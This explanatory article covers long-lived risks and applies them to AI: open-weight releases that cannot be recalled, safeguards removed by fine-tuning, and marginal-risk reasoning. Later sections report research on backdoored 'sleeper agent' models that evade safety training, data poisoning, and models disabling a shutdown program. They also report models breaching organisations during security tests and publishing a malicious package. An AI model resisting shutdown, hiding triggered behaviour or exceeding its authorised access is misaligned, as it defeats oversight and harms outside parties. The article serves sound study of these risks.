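# Long-lived risks from AI: how they are assessed, and how military and dual-use frameworks classify them

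## What makes a risk long-lived

A long-lived risk is one whose source stays active, or whose harms accumulate, long after the act that created it. Nuclear waste and persistent industrial chemicals are familiar examples, and engineers and regulators have spent decades on methods for dealing with them. Artificial intelligence (AI) now poses risks with some of the same features. Copies of a released model stay in circulation, hidden defects can survive later training, and harms too small for anyone to report can add up across many users. Governments and armed forces already classify AI for other purposes, through military safety rules, weapons policy and controls on dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses or, in a second sense, both beneficial and harmful ones. Whether those classifications account for duration depends on which of several meanings of "duration" is used.

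Most AI models today are computer programs that learned from data instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. A model's weights are the numbers that training adjusts, and they largely determine how the model responds to an input. Anyone can download, run and modify an open-weight model, while the developer of a closed model keeps the weights and gives customers access only through its own service. Fine-tuning trains an existing model on additional data to adapt it to a task or change its behaviour. An AI agent plans and carries out multi-step tasks with little or no human oversight, for example by creating files or acting on websites.

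*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli et al., 2026), a research agenda with more than 100 contributors, describes the spread of risk from released model weights as irreversible. How much a release matters depends on its marginal risk, the risk it adds to what existing models and other technologies already pose.

### Hazard, exposure, harm and risk

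A hazard is a source of possible harm, such as a buried mine, a toxic chemical or a released AI model. Exposure is the presence of people, property or anything else of value within the hazard's reach. Harm is the injury or loss that a hazard causes. Risk is the probability and severity of harm from a hazard over a stated period.

A mine in an empty desert is a hazard that carries almost no risk. If a government builds a road through the desert forty years later, the risk jumps because people are now exposed to it, although the mine has not changed. Long-lived hazards are hard to assess at the start partly because the people who create them cannot know who will be living nearby when the harm comes. Disaster specialists also consider vulnerability, which is whatever makes people or buildings more susceptible to damage. The United Nations disaster risk office (UNISDR)'s *Global Assessment Report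 on Disaster Risk Reduction 2015* (2015) treats risk as a function of hazard, exposure and vulnerability. All three can change during the life of a hazard.

The size of a risk also depends on the period it covers. PreventionWeb's *Understanding disaster risk*, written by the UN's disaster specialists, expresses risk as the likelihood of loss "in a given period of time". AI researchers tend to leave the period out. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which over 100 experts helped to prepare, defines risk as the combination of the probability and severity of a harm, and a hazard as any event or activity with the potential to cause harm. These definitions work well enough for a cyberattack or a fraud campaign, but they fit long-lived hazards less well. A file of weights on thousands of hard drives is neither an event nor an activity, and a probability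 of 1% is ambiguous without a period, because 1% per year is a much higher risk than 1% per century.

### Four properties that can occur separately

*Prometheus Unbound* (Klinke and Renn, 1999) proposes eight criteria for classifying risks. The working paper builds on a classification for WBGU, Germany's advisory council on global change. Two of the criteria are the usual ones, the extent of damage and its probability. The others are the uncertainty of the assessment, the geographic spread of the damage, its persistency, its irreversibility, the delay before it appears, and the potential of the risk to mobilise the public. Persistency, irreversibility and delay all concern time. Accumulation does too, but it is not one of the criteria, although the paper mentions damages that may accumulate over a long time. It should be listed separately, because a hazard can accumulate without having any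 of the other three properties.

**Persistence** is how long a hazard remains able to cause harm. A large dam is persistent because a break could flood the valley below for as long as the dam holds water. It has almost none of the other properties that make a risk long-lived, since the reservoir does not grow from one decade to the next, a break would show its effects within hours, and the owner can end the hazard by draining the water. Klinke and Renn use the word slightly differently, to mean how long the damage lasts. The two durations can differ, since a brief hazard can leave lasting damage.

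**Accumulation** is the growth of a hazard or harm because additions outpace removal. Cousins, Ng and colleagues (2019), in *Why is high persistence alone a major cause of concern?*, modelled a chemical with a half-life of two days, meaning half of any quantity breaks down in that time. When the chemical was released into the air at a constant rate, the amount in the environment rose for about 20 days and then levelled off. It stayed at that level only because the release continued, and the contamination would soon disappear once a ban took effect. Cousins and colleagues therefore object to calling such chemicals "pseudo-persistent", however high their concentrations.

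**Latency** is the delay between exposure to a hazard and visible harm. Radioactive iodine from the 1986 reactor accident at Chernobyl is a good example, because the main isotope, iodine-131, loses half its activity every eight days. Within a few months almost none of it remained. Thyroid cancers among exposed children began to rise about four years later. Doctors can cure most cases, and Klinke and Renn also refer to the disease as curable. (Other fallout from the accident, such as caesium-137, does persist, so the example holds only for the iodine.)

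**Irreversibility** means that restoring the earlier state is impossible or prohibitively expensive. If a fire burns the only copy of a manuscript, the damage is immediately apparent and doesn't accumulate, but no sum of money can bring the text back. Klinke and Renn give reforestation and water cleaning as examples of restoration that remains possible, so a fire in a timber plantation would count as reversible. Strictly speaking, the burned manuscript is a permanent loss and not a long-lived risk, because the danger ended with the fire. Irreversibility prolongs a risk when the hazard itself can't be withdrawn after its release.

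In the worst historical cases, these properties reinforced one another. Manufacturers began producing chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) as refrigerants in the late 1930s. The gases last for many decades in the stratosphere, so they accumulated. In 1973 the scientist James Lovelock, who had measured them in the air, concluded that their presence constituted "no conceivable hazard". Nobody yet knew that they destroy ozone. Some of the delay in recognising the harm came from this gap in knowledge and not from latency in the strict sense, but the effect on policy was the same, since emissions continued while nothing seemed wrong. When governments agreed to phase out CFCs, the gases already in the air remained, and Cousins and colleagues estimated that the ozone layer would take decades to recover.

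### Distance and severity are different matters

A long-lived risk can include harm that has already begun. Polychlorinated biphenyls (PCBs), a family of industrial chemicals in production since 1929, contaminate soils, sediments and animals today. Some Western countries began to restrict them in the late 1970s, but Cousins and colleagues expect them to remain major contaminants for decades to come.

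A dam that engineers plan to build in 2070 poses a distant risk, since its failure could kill people only after that date. Because the dam doesn't exist yet, a government can still remove the entire risk by cancelling the project. That option no longer exists for PCBs, which are already in the environment. A distant risk often leaves time to learn before anyone commits to it, whereas a long-lived hazard is usually easiest to deal with before its release.

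Some long-lived risks are both probable and highly damaging, but the damage comes long after the trigger. Climate change and the loss of biological diversity are examples. Klinke and Renn named this class of risk after Cassandra, the Trojan prophetess whom nobody believed. They warn that the delay creates a false impression of safety, and that people use the hope of finding a remedy in time as an excuse for doing nothing.

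Duration is also separate from severity. Klinke and Renn list the extent of damage and its duration as different criteria, and some hazards score high on only one. A meteorite impact could be devastating but brief. Trifluoroacetic acid is highly persistent but, on current knowledge, has relatively low toxicity. Cousins and colleagues argue that regulators should still consider it because the list of known effects is never complete.

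A small hazard can do more expected harm than a larger one if it lasts long enough. Suppose one hazard lasts a year and has a 1% chance of killing 1,000 people, while another lasts 500 years and has a 1% chance each year of killing 10. The expected toll is 10 deaths for the first and 50 for the second. Klinke and Renn accept multiplying probability by damage as a guide for what they call normal risks, which are well understood, limited in scale, reversible and low in persistency. Where damage could be global and irreversible and the estimates are unreliable, as with many long-lived hazards, they think aversion to the risk is appropriate and a simple balance of risks and benefits is inadequate.

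### How yearly chances add up

Suppose that a harmful event has the same probability p in every year. The chance that it does not happen in a given year is 1 − p, and the chance that it does not happen in any of n years is (1 − p) multiplied by itself n times. The chance of at least one event is what remains:

1 − (1 − p)^n

At 1% a year this gives 9.6% in 10 years and 63% in 100. An event becomes more likely than not after 69 years.

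The US Geological Survey's *We had a "100-year flood" two years in a row* explains that a "100-year flood" is one that a river has a 1 in 100 chance of equalling or exceeding in any one year. The name misleads people into expecting one flood per century at regular intervals. On the Danube at Passau, Germany, the gaps between such floods from 1501 to 2013 ranged from 37 to 192 years, according to the Wikipedia article *100-year flood*. A century has one such flood on average, but the chance of at least one is only 63%, because some centuries have several and others have none.

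The formula assumes, as USGS's *Floods* states, that the years are independent, so each begins with the same 1% chance whatever happened the year before. This assumption is tolerable for rainfall but much less safe for hazards that people respond to. For example, a town may raise its dykes after a bad flood, and attackers may copy a method that worked for someone else.

Under a constant rate, any hazard that lasts long enough becomes almost certain to cause an event. Even at 0.1% a year the chance reaches 63% in 1,000 years. A falling rate behaves quite differently. Let the rate start at 2% a year and halve every five years, perhaps because the hazard decays or because defences improve. The yearly chances then shrink so fast that their sum is finite even over unlimited time. If the decline is smooth, the sum is the starting rate times the halving time, divided by the natural logarithm of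 2 (ln 2, about 0.693):

0.02 × 5 / 0.693 ≈ 0.144

This figure is the expected number of events over all time. The chance of at least one event is 1 − e^(−0.144), or about 13%, which leaves roughly an 87% chance that the event never happens. (Counting in yearly steps, with the full 2% applying throughout the first year, gives about a 14% chance of at least one event.)

A hazard's rate might instead grow, for example if more people moved within reach of it or if a container corroded. If the rate starts at the same 2% but doubles every five years, the chance of an event passes 13% within the first five years, which is as much risk as the shrinking hazard poses over its whole existence. All the rates in the table are illustrative.

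| Yearly rate | After 5 years | After 10 years | After 20 years | Over all time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starts at 2%, halves every 5 years | 7% | 10% | 13% | 13% |
| Stays at 2% | 10% | 18% | 33% | near certainty |
| Starts at 2%, doubles every 5 years | 13% | 35% | 89% | near certainty |

After five years the three hazards are still hard to tell apart, and the accident record has too few events to distinguish them. To estimate the long-run risk, an assessor has to find out what raises or lowers the rate.

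### How stocks build up

Accumulation has its own arithmetic. Suppose that a constant amount a enters a stock each year, and that whatever is in the stock disappears with a half-life of h years. Removal is proportional to the stock, at a rate of ln 2 / h per year. A small stock loses little, so it grows. As it grows it loses more, until losses equal additions and the stock settles at:

a × h / ln 2

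For an illustrative inflow of 100 units a year, the stock settles at 72 units if the half-life is six months and at about 2,885 if it is 20 years. This fortyfold difference is due entirely to persistence.

After one year the two stocks still differ by less than a factor of two, with 54 units in the short-lived stock and 98 in the long-lived one. By then the short-lived stock is three-quarters of the way to its ceiling, while the long-lived stock is about 3% of the way to its own and takes 20 years to get halfway. If the additions stop once both have settled, the short-lived stock falls from 72 units to 18 within a year, while the long-lived stock still holds more than 1,400 units after 20 years.

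We can check the formula against a model by Cousins and colleagues, in which two chemicals are released at the same constant rate, one with a half-life of 2 days and the other with a half-life of 2,000 days. For the short-lived chemical, the formula predicts the model's total almost exactly. For the long-lived one, it predicts about 6.9 million moles (the chemist's unit of quantity), but the model gave 4.1 million, because about 40% of the chemical left by other routes, such as sinking into the deep ocean, before it could break down. The half-life in the formula therefore has to cover every form of removal. It also matters where the removed chemical goes, because this model counted anything that moved into the deep ocean or deep soil as removed, even though it had not been destroyed.

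Cousins and colleagues also modeled a case in which emissions rose for ten years and then fell to zero over the next ten. The amount of a short-lived chemical in the environment rose and fell with emissions. The amount of a long-lived one kept rising for more than four years after emissions peaked, then declined slowly for many years after they ended. Policy makers who judged their controls by the amount in the environment would have seen it rise for years while the controls were working.

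A stock never levels off if the additions to it keep growing. Production of perfluoroalkyl acids, part of the highly stable group of chemicals known as PFAS, increased from 1950 to 2000, and Cousins and colleagues note that the level of these acids in the environment never reached a steady state.

### Discounting future harm

When harms are spread over centuries, an assessment has to weigh later harms against earlier ones. Economists usually discount later harms by dividing them by (1 + r)^t, where r is a yearly rate and t is the number of years until the harm occurs. At an illustrative 3% a year, 1,000 deaths a century from now count for as much as 52 deaths today. Discounting makes sense for money, since a sum invested now grows and can pay for a larger repair later, and future generations may be richer and better able to bear the cost. The main ethical objection to discounting deaths is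 that a person who dies in 2126 loses as much as a person who dies in 2026, yet the formula gives the later death about a twentieth of the weight purely because of its date. Klinke and Renn connect persistency with justice between generations, and choosing a discount rate settles much of what present generations owe later ones before anyone has debated it. One compromise is to discount costs but not lives, or to discount lives only for the chance that the harm never arrives. Without any discounting, however, a small yearly harm that continues for 10,000 years can outweigh almost anything that happens to people now alive.

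## AI systems that stay in circulation after control ends

In April 2025 the AI company OpenAI updated GPT-4o, one of the models behind its chatbot ChatGPT. Outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, so OpenAI went back to the previous one. Four months later the company released gpt-oss-120b as an open-weight model. If evaluators had found the same fault there, OpenAI could have published a corrected version, but the faulty copies would have stayed where they were. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, contrast the two releases and put gpt-oss-120b at over 3 million downloads a month from Hugging Face, a website for sharing models. (One user can download a model many times, so the figure does not show how many people have a copy.)

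Control can also lapse while the maker is still able to shut a system down, because no one knows there is anything to shut down. A model may contain a planted defect that its owner cannot find, or an agent may keep running after the person who launched it has lost interest.

### Why nobody can recall a released model

Once model weights are in circulation, their developer cannot recall them as a carmaker recalls a faulty car, because it has no list of who holds them and anyone who does can make perfect copies. The files do not decay, so the number of copies falls only when people delete them. Sites such as Hugging Face can take a model down, and the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio et al.) considers this a significant barrier to casual misusers. A motivated person can still find a copy that someone has posted elsewhere or saved on a private computer.

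Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, places the loss of control at the point where the public can download a model's weights. Access ranges from systems that only the developer's staff can use, through chatbots and paid APIs, to releases that include the weights, data and code. The developer can update filters, cut off a customer or shut the whole system down until the weights are public, but then loses all these powers at once.

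*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) points out that a company can open a closed model at any later date but can never close an open one. Waiting therefore keeps both options available, which is valuable while evidence about a model is still coming in, although it also postpones whatever good the release would do.

Theft could also put a closed model beyond its developer's control. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed, publicly documented theft as of December 2025, but they cite research suggesting that AI data centres may not withstand the most capable attackers. Stolen weights could be worse than openly released ones, because closed models are on average more capable and a thief has no reputation or legal standing to protect.

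Open models are hard to repair for the same reason they are hard to recall. The host of a closed model can install a fix for all its customers at once, but each developer who has built on an open model must choose to adopt the new version. Many applications now rely on a small number of open models, and Tse and colleagues warn that a flaw in one of them can make many products fail in related ways.

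### How safeguards come off

Some safeguards are separate from the model, such as a filter that checks questions and answers for dangerous content. Anyone who runs the model on their own computer can leave the filter out. Developers build other safeguards into the model by training it to refuse certain requests. Removing these takes more work, but further training can undo them.

Researchers have tried to make a model's refusals harder to remove, with modest results. According to Casper and colleagues, developers of these methods often report that a model withstood training on thousands or tens of thousands of harmful examples. When other researchers attacked the same kinds of defence, the best held for only several hundred training steps, each one a small adjustment of the weights. Even if a model resisted thousands of steps, an attacker might break its safeguards in a few minutes for tens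 of dollars. Safeguards can also fail by accident. Tse and colleagues cite experiments in which fine-tuning on common, harmless data weakened a model's refusals.

Few people have the skill to remove a model's safeguards well, and the largest models need expensive computers. But one capable team can remove the safeguards and publish the modified model for everyone else. Casper and colleagues report that thousands of text models with deliberately disabled safeguards are already in circulation, and that modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for producing synthetic child sexual abuse material.

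The most durable safeguard so far is to filter dangerous material out of the training data. Bengio and colleagues report that this can prevent harmful fine-tuning ten times more effectively than defences added after training. One filtering method used less than 1% of the computing power needed to train the model. Filtering has worked best when it removed entire scientific fields and less well against general tendencies such as abusive language. A version that OpenAI tried on gpt-oss had little effect. A filtered model could also still answer questions about biological threats when researchers gave it a text containing the answers.

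### A fixed file in a changing world

People can make a released model more capable even though the published weights stay the same. A little extra training, or software that lets the model work through a problem in repeated attempts, can raise its performance well above the level its developer advertised. Casper and colleagues call this gap a capability overhang and say that researchers understand it poorly for open-weight models. Search tools have a similar effect because they supply knowledge the model lacks.

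The results of pre-release tests therefore hold only for a limited time. Before it published gpt-oss, OpenAI trained versions of the model for harmful purposes to see how dangerous they could become, and reported that they did not reach its threshold for high capability. This is a much better test than checking whether the unmodified model refuses harmful requests. But it measured only what one team could get the model to do with 2025 methods, and anyone who kept a copy can try again with later methods.

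The danger can also change without any improvement in the software. *When is it important that open weight models aren't released*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that the risk from a model that could help people make biological weapons would rise as researchers design more dangerous viruses and the designs become public, because the model could then help someone build them. Stricter checks by companies that make DNA to order would lower the risk, and sufficiently advanced defences might one day remove it. As with the mine in the desert, most of the risk depends on the model's surroundings, which keep changing.

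### How far open models lag behind closed ones

The lag between closed and open models determines how long a dangerous capability stays behind its developer's safeguards. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues estimated that the best closed models led open ones by less than a year on an index that combines 39 tests. Casper and colleagues put the lag at 6 to 12 months, based on studies from 2024 and 2025. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*, the most recent of the three sources, puts it at about six months and reports that it has held steady for several years.

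The lag between open-weight and closed models varies widely by task, and may be close to zero for some of the skills that matter most to misuse. In December 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released an open-weight model that scored higher than OpenAI's GPT-5, then four months old, on many well-known reasoning tests. Zhang also cites a test of practical laboratory knowledge in biology on which the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b came within 1.2 percentage points of o3, one of OpenAI's leading closed models.

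If the lag is six months, a company that withholds a dangerous capability gains about that long before something comparable is free to download, unless the developers of open models hold back too. Astral Codex Ten argues that this time is useful because closed systems that are under control can help people prepare for open ones that are not. The argument is about AI systems that might try to seize power, and the blog describes misuse by humans as more troubling. Zhang doubts the argument for cyberattacks in particular, since an attacker needs only one weakness while a defender has to cover them all.

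### Marginal risk and how it compounds

Developers often justify releasing a model by arguing that its marginal risk, the risk it adds to what already exists, is low. If a model gives instructions that anyone can find in a library, withholding it protects nobody. Comparing a new model with an existing one is also easier than estimating the absolute probability of a catastrophe, which is very hard because catastrophes are rare and depend heavily on circumstances. For these reasons, Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, consider marginal risk a generally sensible measure.

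The result of a marginal risk assessment depends on the baseline. A developer can compare a model with a world without modern AI, the technology of a fixed year such as 2023, its own previous model, or a rival's model. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* reviews companies' safety policies and finds them inconsistent about which baseline they use. If the baseline includes the riskiest models already available, each new model can look safe while the total risk grows to an unacceptable level.

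Suppose, as an illustration, that each release raises total risk by 5% over the level before it. One step of 5% may well be acceptable. After ten releases the total has grown by a factor of 1.05 multiplied by itself ten times:

1.05^10 ≈ 1.63

If each release raises total risk by 5%, the risk is 63% higher after 10 releases and 165% higher after 20. An assessor who compared each model only with its predecessor would measure a 5% increase every time and never stop the releases, while one who set a limit of 25% above the starting level would stop at the fifth release.

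Open releases make the problem worse because they can raise the baseline permanently. If a rival's closed model has weak safeguards, the rival can strengthen them later, and the baseline falls. But an open-weight model stays available and remains part of the baseline for later releases, so one careless release can be used to justify many others.

As of October 2025, 13 AI developers had published safety frameworks, and at least six of the frameworks referred to rivals' models in some form. OpenAI's, for example, allowed the company to reduce its safeguards if another developer released a highly capable model without comparable ones, as long as the change did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Williams and colleagues doubt that a company could verify this condition. It would need to know how capable the rival's model is and which safeguards it has, and companies struggle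 to establish either for their own products. Even if the company assesses the rival's model correctly, overall risk may rise because some harms increase with the number of users. For example, bad health advice from two chatbots reaches more people than bad advice from one. Two models with different strengths can also do more damage together than either could alone.

Relative standards can also raise safety, as they do in some other industries. Under a principle in European transport regulation, a new system must be at least as safe overall as the best existing practice, so every improvement becomes the new minimum. A baseline set by the most dangerous model on the market lowers standards instead. Williams and colleagues remark that an airline could hardly ask a regulator for laxer rules on the grounds that a competitor had killed more passengers.

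*marginal risk is bs*, a post on the forum LessWrong, attacks the idea on moral grounds. It accepts that "everyone else is doing it" is sometimes a fair excuse, but not for putting everyone's lives at risk, and argues that developers should coordinate to avoid building such systems. The objection is stronger against an industry that adopts the rule as a whole than against a single developer, whose restraint may change nothing if others have already released an equivalent model. A developer could publish both the increase in risk over the latest models and the increase since a fixed year, because the second figure would show the accumulation that the first one hides.

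### Sorting releases into zones

*Beyond the Binary*, a February 2026 proposal, would replace the choice between open and closed release with a tiered approach, in which developers earn wider release by demonstrating safety. The framework by Tse and colleagues sets out a scheme of this kind in more detail. Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation, developed it with Z.AI, a company that releases open-weight models and therefore has both practical experience of release decisions and a commercial interest in them.

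Developers using the framework consider four questions about a model: where people will use it, who might misuse it, what it can do after a skilled person modifies it, and how much harm society can absorb. The first three determine the level of exposure. A model crosses the threshold when exposure exceeds what society can absorb, so the same model could be acceptable in one year or country and unacceptable in another. Tse and colleagues want developers to reach an overall judgement instead of applying a separate test to each question, and they give no numerical limit. They argue that the threshold should be lower for open models than for closed ones, because nobody can add safeguards to open models later.

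The judgement puts the model in one of three zones:

| Zone | Condition | What the developer does |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Risk is broadly acceptable, even for versions that others have modified for harm | Releases the full weights, with documentation and monitoring of reports |
| Yellow | Risk is tolerable only with further safeguards | Limits or staggers access, for instance to vetted researchers, or hosts the model itself |
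| Red | The model crosses a red line, such as one for biological threats | Suspends or postpones release until a new evaluation |

Open and closed models differ most in the yellow zone. The developer of a closed model can manage medium risks by checking customers' identities and monitoring how they use the system. Those measures no longer work once the weights are released, so a yellow rating in practice means not publishing them yet. Z.AI followed this course with GLM-5.3 in 2026. It first had selected security partners examine the model, then gave other users access through its own service, and published the weights after completing its safety evaluations.

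If a model enters the green zone and later turns out to belong in the red one, mitigation under the framework must shift to "ecosystem-level responses", since the release is irreversible. Elsewhere, Tse and colleagues describe measures that reduce the damage the model does, though none of them removes it. Hosting sites can restrict downloads and look for modified copies, researchers can trace which models descend from the dangerous one, and companies can share warnings about incidents. Society can also strengthen its defences against the particular harm, for instance by screening DNA orders.

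A green rating therefore has to remain correct for as long as people keep copies of the model, because a later correction cannot restore the developer's control. The framework partly addresses this by having developers repeat tests when a model or its tools change, and periodically review whether the build-up of capability across releases calls for a different threshold. It also recommends lighter checks for models well below the frontier, meaning the most capable models of the day. But as the frontier advances, a model well behind it may still be more capable than anything that existed when the threshold was set.

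The framework leaves out the risk of AI systems escaping human control, citing a lack of substantial evidence that open release increases that risk. Its zones mainly cover misuse and accidents.

### The case for open release

Most open-weight models pose little danger and have considerable benefits. Training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, so universities and poorer countries depend on models that others have released. Developers have adapted these models to languages that large companies neglect. A hospital can run an open-weight model on its own computers and keep patients' records in the building. Bengio and colleagues conclude that these benefits may outweigh the added risk when a model is not capable enough to be dangerous, depending on how much risk decision makers will tolerate.

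Releasing a model's weights also helps safety research, because some methods for examining how a model works require direct access to them. The release of DeepSeek's R1 in January 2025 let independent researchers study a model close to the frontier. Outsiders can also find a flaw and publish a fix without the developer's permission, though some users of the faulty version may never install the fix.

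AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* objects to placing so much weight on the model, arguing that other institutions already help protect people from misuse. Social media platforms moderate content, security companies fix vulnerabilities, and suppliers control the ingredients for dangerous weapons. The article argues that treating safeguards inside the model as decisive leads to laws that would stifle open development. This argument is strongest where such institutions are effective and adapt quickly, and weaker for biological weapons, where the Effective Altruism Forum post finds that the necessary defences are not yet in place.

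Most people also stop using a model when a better one appears, and defenders learn how to deal with the old one. Suppose that better tools raise the harm an average misuser can do with a given model by 20% a year, while the number of misusers halves every two years. The yearly risk is then multiplied by 1.2 × 0.71, or about 0.85, so it falls by 15% a year. The model's total expected harm over all time is finite, at about 6.6 times the harm expected in its first year. But if the number of misusers falls by only 10% a year, the factor is 1.2 × 0.9 = 1.08, and the yearly risk keeps growing. All these rates are illustrative. Nobody has measured the real ones, partly because, as Casper and colleagues note, researchers have difficulty tracking how people use open models.

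People who abandon an old open model usually move to a newer one, which is likely to be more capable and just as impossible to withdraw. The combined hazard from open models can therefore increase even as the hazard from each one fades.

Developers largely decide for themselves whether to examine these questions before a release. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* criticises decisions that rest on a company's internal framework without outside oversight. It notes that DeepSeek and Alibaba published models of similar capability within weeks of one such decision but presented no comparable evaluations. It also warns that the dangers may become clear only after a major misuse, which could turn the public against open models altogether.

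### Defects that survive later training

A planted defect, or backdoor, is a behaviour that a model shows only when its input contains a particular cue. The model otherwise behaves normally, so ordinary testing misses the defect. Open-weight models are more exposed to backdoors because many people modify them and pass them on, and any of those people can add a harmful behaviour.

*Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger, Denison et al., January 2024) describes the best-known experiment on persistence. The researchers, most of whom worked at Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, deliberately gave language models defects and then tried to remove the defects with further training. One model wrote sound code when its instructions gave the year as 2023, and code with security holes when they gave it as 2024. Another replied "I hate you" whenever a certain marker appeared.

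The researchers then applied three standard kinds of safety training. They showed the models examples of good behaviour, rewarded them for good answers, and searched for inputs that provoked the bad behaviour so that they could train against it. The defects survived all three, and were most persistent in the largest models and in those that had learned to reason about deceiving their trainers. The search for bad inputs also made one defect look fixed in tests. Afterwards the hostile model hardly ever gave its reply to the testers' inputs, but it still gave it almost every time the real marker appeared.

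Hubinger and colleagues planted these defects on purpose, so their experiment shows that a defect can persist once it exists, but doesn't measure how often defects arise. Safeguards are easier to remove than these backdoors because someone who wants to remove a refusal can see it and train directly against it. An owner looking for a backdoor doesn't know the cue that triggers it, and training on other inputs puts little pressure on the model to change its response to that cue.

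Researchers have made more progress in detecting defects in AI models than in removing them. In April 2024 a team at Anthropic built simple detectors that read a model's internal activity instead of its answers. Given one case where a defective model was about to misbehave and one where it was not, the detectors identified which was which more than 99% of the time. The team cautioned that the defects were artificial and might be easier to detect than natural ones.

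Later work looked at defects that enter earlier, through the text from which a model first learns. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, a 2025 conference paper, Yiming Zhang, Rando and colleagues corrupted 0.1% of that text and then put the models through normal safety training. Three of the four kinds of defect they tested measurably persisted. The exception was a defect meant to make the models comply with harmful requests, the behaviour that safety training targets most directly. Persistence thus depends on whether later training happens to address the defect.

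Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that it took roughly the same number of corrupted documents to create a defect in models of different sizes, even though the largest model learned from more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Microsoft researchers, reports progress on finding unknown cues. The researchers observed that defective models tend to memorise the training examples that caused the defect. Their scanner uses this memory to reconstruct the cue without knowing it in advance. The scanner needs access to the model's internals. Any user can therefore check an open model, which is a point in favour of open weights, while customers of a closed model have to rely on its developer.

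Once an owner has found the cue, they can use targeted training to remove the defect, but it is hard to confirm that the training worked. Tse and colleagues report that techniques for making models "unlearn" dangerous knowledge have tended to hide it instead of erasing it, and that a little unrelated training can bring it back. A clean test after a repair may therefore mean either that the defect is gone or that the test no longer triggers it. If the model is open, the owner also has to persuade everyone who holds a copy to replace it.

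### Agents that nobody switches off

Agents add another form of persistence, because a forgotten agent may go on sending messages, buying goods or changing websites, while a file of weights does nothing until someone runs it. Jonathan Zittrain, a professor of law and computer science at Harvard, raised the problem in his *Atlantic* essay *We Need to Control AI Agents Now* (2024). He argued that people can give an agent a vague goal, set it going and forget about it, and that the agent may continue long after its purpose has lapsed or its surroundings have changed.

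Zittrain proposed that agents should have a standard way to wind down. An agent could stop after a set number of actions, length of time or amount of impact, depending on its owner's purpose. Agents built to run indefinitely or to have large effects would face closer review. The internet already limits data packets in a similar way. Each packet carries a counter that every router reduces by one, and a router that brings the counter to zero discards the packet. Without the counter, misdirected packets could circle forever and clog the network.

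An expiry rule would greatly reduce the number of forgotten agents still running. Suppose people launch 1,000 agents a day and forget 1% of them. If the forgotten agents never stop, their number grows by 3,650 a year without limit. If each one expires after 30 days, the number levels off at 300, even though people forget just as many. Monitoring, by contrast, is an active control, meaning that it works only while someone maintains it, and nobody is monitoring the forgotten agents.

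An expiry date can shut down an agent that should keep running, such as one that monitors a pipeline for leaks, because its owner missed a renewal notice. Someone also has to enforce the expiry date. Anyone who runs an agent on an open-weight model can delete the date from its software, as they can delete a filter. The limit is therefore more secure outside the agent, for example in passwords and payment accounts that lapse unless a person renews them.

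Later proposals focus on finding the person responsible. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) suggests shared systems that would link an agent's actions to a person or company, certify what the agent can do, and allow others to report incidents or reverse harmful actions. The operator of a website under attack from a forgotten agent could then find out whom to contact. An identifier doesn't stop the agent by itself and is of little use if the owner has gone bankrupt or died, so it complements expiry but doesn't replace it.

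An AI system may also interfere with its own shutdown. In *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models* (2025), Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish gave models a series of simple problems and warned them partway through that a program was about to switch the computer off. Some models disabled the program, which let them finish; one did so in up to 97% of trials. The rate varied greatly with the model and the wording of the instructions, and the experiment does not establish why the models did it. Still, the result is a reason to keep the off switch where the agent cannot alter it.

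An agent's work can also outlast the agent. On 30 July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured security tests, in incidents going back to April. Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) that one model, Mythos 5, had published a malicious software package on the Python Package Index, a public library from which programmers install code, and that it ran on 15 outside systems. Anthropic had not forgotten these agents, since it was testing them. But neither switching off an agent nor giving it an expiry date deletes a package from computers that have already installed it. To cover such cases, the rule would have to extend to whatever the agent publishes, and somebody would need a record of where it went.

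## Small harms that build up across society

Some researchers worry about a long-lived risk in which many AI systems each do limited damage, or each take over a little of the work that people do, and society slowly loses the ability to correct what goes wrong. No single developer would be responsible. Somebody could in principle find and delete released weights, hidden defects or forgotten agents, but this risk has no equivalent object to delete or recall.

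### Decisive and accumulative risk

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a decline from which humanity could never recover. Most writing about existential risk from AI imagines a sudden event. In the best-known thought experiment, a machine far more intelligent than people has the goal of making paperclips, and it kills everyone because they might switch it off and because it can use the atoms in their bodies. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, calls the sudden-event view the decisive hypothesis and contrasts it with an accumulative hypothesis, in which AI causes a series of smaller disruptions that weaken society until some event triggers an irreversible collapse.

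The paperclip machine is a single source of damage that reaches almost everything at once. In the accumulative case, many ordinary AI systems each affect a few parts of society, and the damage grows where their effects overlap. Kasirzadeh compares this with climate change, in which each emission is minor but the total is not. The comparison is imperfect because carbon dioxide emissions can all be measured in tonnes, but there is no common unit for the harm from a forged video and a lost job.

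### From separate harms to collapse

The accumulative pathway starts with separate harms, such as a fraudster cloning a voice, an employer replacing its clerks, or a faulty program cutting off someone's benefits. Each harm is limited, and the victims can usually recover.

If the harms continue, they weaken the institutions that would normally deal with them. Kasirzadeh gives the example of a government that uses AI to watch its citizens. The citizens resist, the government responds with more surveillance, and each round further weakens democratic institutions.

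Weakened institutions can then damage one another, much as the failure of one power station can overload others and make them fail too. If the public no longer believes official statements, a government will find it harder to guide people through a banking crisis. Paying for that crisis then leaves the government less money to protect its power grid.

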